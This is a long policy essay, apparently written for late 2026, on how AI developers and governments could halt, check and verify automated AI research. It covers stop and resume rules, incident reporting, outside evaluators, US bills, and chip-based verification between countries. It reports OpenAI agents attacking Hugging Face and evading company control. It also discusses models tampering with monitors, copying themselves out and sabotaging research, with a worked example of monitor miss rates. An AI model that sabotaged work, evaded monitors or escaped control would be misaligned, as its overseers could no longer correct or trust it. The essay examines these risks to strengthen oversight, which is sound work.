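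Existing rules barely address the stage when AI does much of the research but people still direct it. At OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement, the specific safeguard is better security, which protects the model from theft but doesn't limit what research the company may give it. The next threshold, Critical, requires development to halt. A shared protocol needs rules for the period between those two thresholds.

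Researchers do not yet know how to write all of these rules. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out what they would need in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an agreement on research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. For loss of control and automated AI development, the priorities include:

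- evaluations that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested, with secure access for independent testers;
- ways to assess whether models can and do undermine human control, with red lines clear enough to apply in practice;
- ways to check the AI systems that developers now use to oversee other AI systems.

The contributors call this a scientific consensus, not a policy document, so none of them has agreed to slow down or stop. It is still useful evidence that Chinese and American experts can agree on what a protocol is missing. They also found that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, so waiting for the research would be a poor excuse for delaying the rest of a protocol.

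### Reporting incidents

OpenAI's staff took about seven weeks to understand the warning signs they had seen in May 2026. The early signs of a serious incident often look minor, so a reporting rule must cover near misses. It should state which events must be reported, to whom and how soon.

Signatories of the EU code must send a first report within two days if a model causes serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying itself out of the company), ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that investigates slowly also reports late. Under a shared protocol, the deadlines could instead run from the first alert, and companies could correct their reports later.

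OpenAI now investigates failures of its safeguards even if they did no harm, and discloses them where it can. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the company's Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. A shared protocol would also need to include immediate private warnings to other developers, because they may be using the same software and a public report of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers.

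*Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code forbids models to resist shutdown or hide their reasoning. These are good goals for training, but a company cannot guarantee that a trained model will meet them, so a protocol would have to treat each violation as an incident to report and investigate.

### Stopping, resuming and deciding

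OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 tested its own stopping rule. The company paused after the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It also held back its largest planned run until it had "more evidence of alignment", as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the company's first model at that level and described the stronger safeguards for its release.

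So the threshold did change what OpenAI did, somewhat to the company's disadvantage. But OpenAI's rule is to halt until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI writes that standard itself. If it writes the standard only after a model has crossed the threshold, it can choose one that it already meets. "More evidence" has a similar weakness, since a single extra test would provide it. Nothing suggests that OpenAI acted in bad faith, but a rival that wanted to resume quickly could follow the same rule, and nobody could show that it had broken its word.

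Developers should agree on numerical conditions for resuming development before a pause begins. Suppose a model tampers with its monitor in one run out of 1,000, and the company retrains it and runs 1,000 more tests without seeing any tampering. Even if the retraining had done nothing, there would be a 37% chance of that result (0.999^1,000). It would take about 3,000 clean runs to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all, and about 30,000 to show a tenfold improvement. The tests should also use new cases, because a model or a monitor can improve on familiar cases and remain just as bad on others.

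A protocol must also define which work a halt covers. A sensible halt would cover further capability training and the use of the model to build successors, but allow safety research on it in containment. Halting only the final training run would let researchers keep improving their methods and make up the lost time afterwards, while halting all work with the model would prevent them from studying what went wrong.

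At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. The leaders therefore weigh the danger against revenue and competition in the same decision. That may be unavoidable for an ordinary release, but it is a poor way to decide when to end a halt. A protocol could let any of several people stop a training run and require all of them to agree before it resumes. At least one of them should have no responsibility for products or profits. The halt should not expire if they fail to agree, because the company could then resume the run just by waiting.

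Companies would have to tell each other some of what they now keep secret. Suleyman has said that coordination would mean developers disclosing their models' capabilities to third parties (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*). Without that disclosure, a company could not know whether its rivals had reached a threshold at which they were supposed to stop.

### One model, from first warning to resumed training

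Suppose the developers of a model called Heron have agreed, under such a protocol, to stop when a model succeeds half the time on research projects that would take a skilled person 500 hours, or about three months. The warning level is a quarter of that, 125 hours.

In March, Heron reaches 140 hours. The developer warns the other companies in the protocol and starts work on the next safeguards. If Heron's ability doubles every four months, it will reach the threshold around mid-October. The developer also stops Heron from changing its own monitors and lists the decisions about Heron's successor that only people may make.

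A test in early September gives a best estimate of 430 hours, with a plausible range of 300 to 620. The protocol requires developers to use the top of the range, so training stops within the hour. Customers continue to use older models, and the safety team can still study Heron in containment.

The developer's previous safety case relied on Heron being unable to do serious research without help, which is no longer true. The new case must show that Heron would not sabotage the research it is given, or that people would catch the sabotage. Evaluators find no sabotage in 3,000 varied research tasks, which supports a rate below 0.1%. They then stage 300 sabotage attempts, and the monitor misses two. This result only supports a miss rate of no more than about 2.1%, but the protocol allows at most 1%, so training cannot resume.

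The team improves the monitor and writes 300 new attempts, since the monitor has now learned from the old ones. The monitor catches all 300. A separate team then looks for flaws in the safety case and finds that nearly half of the 3,000 research tasks are small variations on one template, a problem the developer would have missed if it had treated the protocol as a form to fill in and only counted the tasks. The developer has to replace them and repeat the test, which takes another month.

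Together, the two results support an estimate of fewer than one undetected attempt in 100,000 runs. If Heron does 10,000 runs a day, there could still be one undetected attempt every ten days. The safety case must therefore also show that a single successful attempt could not do much harm, both because containment would limit the damage and because a person would have to approve any change to the next model's goals.

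In early December everyone with a veto agrees to resume, but only until Heron reaches 1,000 hours, when the developer must stop again and make a new case. At the old pace that would take about five months. If Heron's own research makes its ability double every two months, it would take less than three, and a model tested every two months could double in ability between tests. The protocol therefore ties the testing schedule to the measured pace of progress. With tests due every quarter of the doubling time, the developer would have to test Heron every two weeks.

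## Who could check that the protocols are followed?

To enforce a safety protocol, someone must be able to see what a developer is doing, judge whether it follows the protocol, and stop it if it does not. At the leading AI companies, only the company's own leaders can do all three. Outside evaluators see only what a company shows them and cannot stop anything. Governments can stop some things, but they usually know much less than the company about what happens before release.

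| Who | What they can see | How they judge | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's leaders | Everything the company records | They decide whether a model is safe enough | Training, internal use and release |
| Outside evaluators | What the company allows | They can warn and, if their contract permits, publish | Nothing |
| US government | Models that companies submit before release | By criteria it keeps secret | Access to a model, through export controls |
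| European Commission | Documents and models it demands under the AI Act | It can evaluate a model itself | Supply of a model in the EU |

The US government intervened to stop or delay frontier models in the summer of 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. An outsider can therefore stop a frontier company from offering a model, but the government acted under few published rules.

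The US government sees unreleased models mainly through a voluntary arrangement that gives it up to 30 days to review each one (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*). The White House does not plan to publish the framework it uses for these reviews (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Without the criteria, nobody outside the government can tell whether officials held a model back because it was dangerous or for some other reason.

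### Three questions for every developer

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to answer three questions in public:

1. Who inside the company can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
2. Who outside the company checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
3. What happens if AI develops new AI too quickly for people to check?

They expect companies to reply with fluent statements of support, so they require an answer to include a named person, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a stop that people have used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never tested its stop can still give an honest answer by saying so.

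OpenAI has partly answered the first question by publishing how fast it can halt a research model and by halting its own training, but it has not answered the second. In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues found no laboratory that had described who outside the company could stop anything.

For the third question, they propose that companies publish two durations for each new generation of models. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to finish a review whose contents it set in advance. They chose "check" rather than "understand" because a team can finish a review but might never finish understanding a model.

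A long review is a warning sign but does not prove that a company has lost control, and a short one may have been careless. Rosenbacke and colleagues care more about "review debt", the unresolved findings that a company carries from one model generation into the next. Suppose a model takes 20 weeks to build and six to review. If each review raises 12 serious questions and staff settle only eight before the next model starts training, the debt grows by four questions every generation, even though reviewing takes much less time than building.

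Companies could manipulate both times, for example by starting to count the building time late or by defining the review so narrowly that it finishes early. An outside supervisor should therefore do the timing. Until one exists, a company can publish its own figures and definitions, and state in advance what it must finish before taking the next step.

This proposal would not slow anybody down by itself, and three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of review. But one company could start on its own next week without revealing anything about its models' capabilities.

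### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord with four layers of checks (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company sets up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to make sure the company fixes the problems the others find.

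The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the arrangement is voluntary. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

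An auditor who occasionally assesses a company's controls will see less than an evaluator who works there every day, so the accord does not fulfil the September promises. Limited access can still be useful. In 2026, an outside review of OpenAI's internal monitoring found gaps, and the company then widened the monitoring's coverage.

Amodei compares resident evaluators with the supervisors whom governments place in banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the comparison shows what his plan lacks. The bank does not choose whether to pay its supervisor, the supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and the final order can freeze a product or block a dividend. An evaluator who has only a desk and a pass has none of this. They suggest that laboratories pay into a common fund, which an independent body would manage, and that supervisors have the power to stop three things:

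- the start of a training run above a stated amount of computing power;
- the release of a model above a stated level of capability;
- the use of autonomous agents outside a sandbox.

A contract could create these powers before any law does. But a company could withdraw from it when a stop threatened years of work, which is when the contract would matter most. Supervisors also need to be willing to use their powers. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad authority over Credit Suisse and had worried about it for years before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

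Career interests, as well as money, can threaten evaluators' independence. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a frontier developer or would like to. A cooling-off period between developer and evaluator jobs would help, but it would shrink an already small pool of experts.

Secrecy is harder to deal with because companies often have good reasons for it. An evaluator with an employee's access will see trade secrets and unfixed security flaws, which the company cannot let them publish. The same confidentiality could hide a failed safety test. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let the supervisor read the full record while the public gets a summary of who made each decision and whether anyone challenged it. The company would have to give a reason and an end date for anything it withheld, and publish every limit on the supervisor's access. This seems a workable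 compromise for trade secrets, but the public would still have to trust the supervisor's reading of the evidence.

Many advocacy groups do not want oversight to depend on the companies' permission. In a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), organisations including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow. They asked for mandatory, independent audits and government-set safety standards.

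### What Congress has proposed

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI that members of the US Congress had put forward by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main requirements | Who could order a stop |
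|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | The government, for dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before an advanced model's release | The government, including by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Federal safety standards, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | The Commerce Secretary, by blocking release or through an emergency order |

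SAFE AI is the only one of the three that deals directly with the pace of development. The regulator could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into building the models. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. A release licence alone would not cover internal prototypes, such as one of the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face.

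None of these proposals is law. SAFE AI has one Republican sponsor and is still a discussion draft. It followed Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The original FRONTIER Act went to House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), but its Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the revised bill. Any bills that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

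Timing is also SAFE AI's main weakness. The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most of the rest would not start for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those parts would start in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. If the length of tasks that AI can do kept doubling every four months, that length would grow about 23-fold during those 18 months.

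The July version of FRONTIER describes in the most detail how an emergency stop could work, although Trahan has since revised the bill. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development or deployment. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the developer could then request a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could appeal to the courts. A company that disobeyed would pay up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

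The fine alone might not deter a company close to a decisive advance. Ignoring one order for six weeks would cost at most $420 million, about half a percent of what Anthropic raised in its share sale. The criminal penalties are probably the stronger deterrent.

The government would also have to show that the danger was great enough to justify stopping a model. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) counted a model evading its developer's control as a catastrophic risk only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's agents evaded the company's control but did little economic damage. To stop them under that definition, officials would have had to argue that much greater harm could follow.

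The bills also differ on whether private organisations or the government should do the testing. Private organisations could grow as demand rose, but they might depend on business from the companies they test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier laboratories. It also warns that government approval works only if the agency has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

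Government testers can come under pressure too. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Government testers therefore need protection from politicians as much as private testers need it from companies.

Some smaller measures would only help officials monitor AI development. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the testing centre to track how far AI can develop its own successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois already have laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of the three new federal proposals would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of FRONTIER would have barred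 states from adding certain new duties.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to start with an international agreement. His office said on 30 November 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called on nations to agree that people must always keep control.

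The G20 is a sensible place to begin because both the United States and China belong to it, but it has no inspectors and its declarations are not legally binding. The compact could set out what governments expect of developers, and perhaps of each other, but somebody else would have to order a stop. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so Britain is unlikely to gain a strong power of its own soon.

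### What countries could observe, declare and hide

A government can inspect companies on its own territory, but if it agrees with a rival to slow down, it also needs evidence that the rival's companies have slowed. The rival's assurances are not enough, because it has an incentive to cheat.

Some evidence is visible from outside. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, so a verifier could compare the number they produce with the number that chip owners declare. Satellite images show large data centres, their cooling equipment and their power supplies. Epoch AI already uses these images and building permits to estimate the capacity of some of the largest sites.

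How visible a training run is depends on how many chips it needs:

Chips = total operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × length of the run in seconds)

Suppose each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. These figures are roughly right for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022.

| Size of training run | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Power needed |
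|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | About 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10^26 operations | About 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10^27 operations | About 290,000 | 400 megawatts |

The largest of these runs needs as much electricity as a medium-sized power station produces, and would be hard to hide. The smallest is the size at which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, but it would fit in an ordinary industrial building, so satellites alone could not enforce that threshold. Newer chips do more work per unit of electricity, and better training methods need fewer operations, so dangerous runs would become harder to see over time.

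Countries could partly verify compliance through declarations and inspections. Each country would list its data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors would visit a random sample of sites to count the chips and check their serial numbers. Operators would then account for how the chips had been used, and inspectors would test those accounts.

Even a small gap in a country's account of its chip use would matter. If a country declared 100,000 chips and could explain 92% of their working time, the unexplained part would equal 8,000 chips running continuously, which could do about 2.8 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. That is nearly three times the AI Act's threshold.

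A country could still easily hide chips by buying them through intermediaries and never declaring them. Hashim and colleagues describe congressional hearings in December 2026 about the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China through the company Megaspeed, where a senator questioned whether Nvidia's chief executive had counted all the chips he said he had. If a manufacturer's own records are in doubt, a foreign inspector will struggle to build a complete list of chips.

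Someone breaking the protocols could also disguise training as ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing goes into having a model attempt tasks, which looks similar to answering customers' questions. This computing can be spread across several sites with fairly slow connections between them. Better training methods and stolen models are even harder to find, because they can fit on a storage device or in somebody's memory. Interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers would probably be more useful than satellites for detecting them.

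### Why missiles were easier

Anthropic uses the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as its comparison. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1987 and banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them.

The two countries exchanged lists of missiles and sites, and inspectors visited to confirm them. The inspectors also watched the missiles being destroyed and could make further visits at short notice. Each country kept inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories. Americans could scan large canisters leaving the Soviet factory, because part of a permitted missile closely resembled part of a banned one.

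Anthropic gives three reasons why AI would be harder to verify:

- Developers can conceal a training run much more easily than a government can conceal a missile silo.
- The inputs have many uses. The chips that train a forbidden model can also serve customers or predict the weather, so inspectors cannot simply count them and order their destruction.
- A developer that secretly carried on while the others paused might inherit the lead, so the temptation to cheat is enormous.

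The first reason is strongest for small runs and much weaker for the largest. The second seems the most serious, because it means inspectors must learn what the chips are doing, which is valuable information to competitors. Missile inspectors needed to know whether a canister contained a banned missile, but not how the missile was designed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* likewise concludes that past arms control is an inadequate model for AI.

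The treaty also shows what can happen after inspections end. They stopped in 2001, as scheduled. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty. An agreement on AI would probably need inspections for as long as it lasted.

### Research on checking what chips do

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit set out one of the first detailed designs for verifying large training runs, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory. The developer would keep a record of its data, code and intermediate versions, which should show how training had produced the snapshots. Governments would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly collect a large number.

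An inspector could test the developer's record by repeating randomly chosen pieces of the training. If a fraction f of the pieces is false and the inspector repeats k of them, the chance of finding at least one false piece is:

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 5% of the record is false, an inspector who repeats 60 pieces has about a 95% chance of catching the cheat. If the record has 10,000 pieces, this takes only 0.6% of the original computing. But if only one of those pieces is false, the chance of finding it falls to 0.6%. However many pieces the inspector repeats, the test cannot reveal a second training run on undeclared chips.

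Training is hard to repeat exactly because different chips round numbers slightly differently, and the differences grow as training continues. An inspector therefore has to tolerate some mismatch, which a cheat can exploit. In 2024 Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh showed how to make training produce identical results on three types of Nvidia chip. They used a version of GPT-2 with about 117 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest models.

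Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can also produce cryptographic evidence that they are genuine and running approved low-level software. This helps verify a declared list of chips, but it does not show whether a chip is training a forbidden model.

Researchers have demonstrated several parts of a verification system on a small scale, but the whole system remains a proposal. In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues at the research organisation RAND reviewed the options and found that countries could eventually use six largely independent approaches, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and whistleblower programmes. Some of the devices did not exist yet, and nobody had tested others against a determined opponent.

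Combining several approaches would help a great deal. If three independent checks each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it 87.5% of the time. But a government that controlled a site might defeat several checks at once, for example by moving forbidden work somewhere inspectors did not know about.

An inspector who repeats part of a training run to check the company's record of it also needs the company's data and code. Researchers have proposed repeating that part on a sealed computer that reveals only whether the record is true. If two countries use this method to check each other, both would have to trust the computer, which is difficult when either might have built it.

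### The July 2026 plan for a verified slowdown

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* reports that the plan, written by six people, proposes a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China as part of a deal among all the major powers. Under this deal, several companies in several countries would move slowly towards superintelligence instead of racing in secret.

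Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six, wants companies to be transparent about everything except their models' weights, so that outside groups can check their work. This would make cheating much harder to hide. It would also give away most trade secrets, and companies outside the deal could use the published methods to catch up. The plan therefore depends on a large majority of capable developers joining, or on limits on the chips that others can get.

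Anthropic says a credible pause requires specifying what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The outline in Axios covers some of these points better than others.

The slowdown would begin with the agreement, not when a model crosses a particular threshold. That avoids arguments about whether a dangerous capability has arrived, but both governments would have to act before they have proof. Kokotajlo and his co-authors acknowledge that politicians may not listen.

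An end date of 2040 gives companies and governments something to plan around. But alignment research might succeed in 2034 or still be failing in 2045, so the agreement would also need safety conditions and a rule for what happens if one country thinks they have been met and the other disagrees.

Outside groups would be able to see and judge the companies' work, but Axios names nobody with the power to settle a dispute between Washington and Beijing. The missile treaty had no judge either. The two sides could discuss complaints in a joint commission, but it failed to resolve the dispute over Russia's missile.

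A panel with members from neutral countries could do better, but its rules would have to discourage false accusations. Each government would be tempted to make them if an accusation forced only the accused country to stop. It would gain very little from doing so if an accusation instead led to an inspection within a few days, with both countries keeping to the slower pace in the meantime.

Neither government seems likely to let a foreign panel halt its most important AI project. In practice, the penalty for cheating would probably be that the other country left the agreement and started racing again. That could deter cheating, but only if inspectors usually found it before the cheating country had gained a worthwhile lead.
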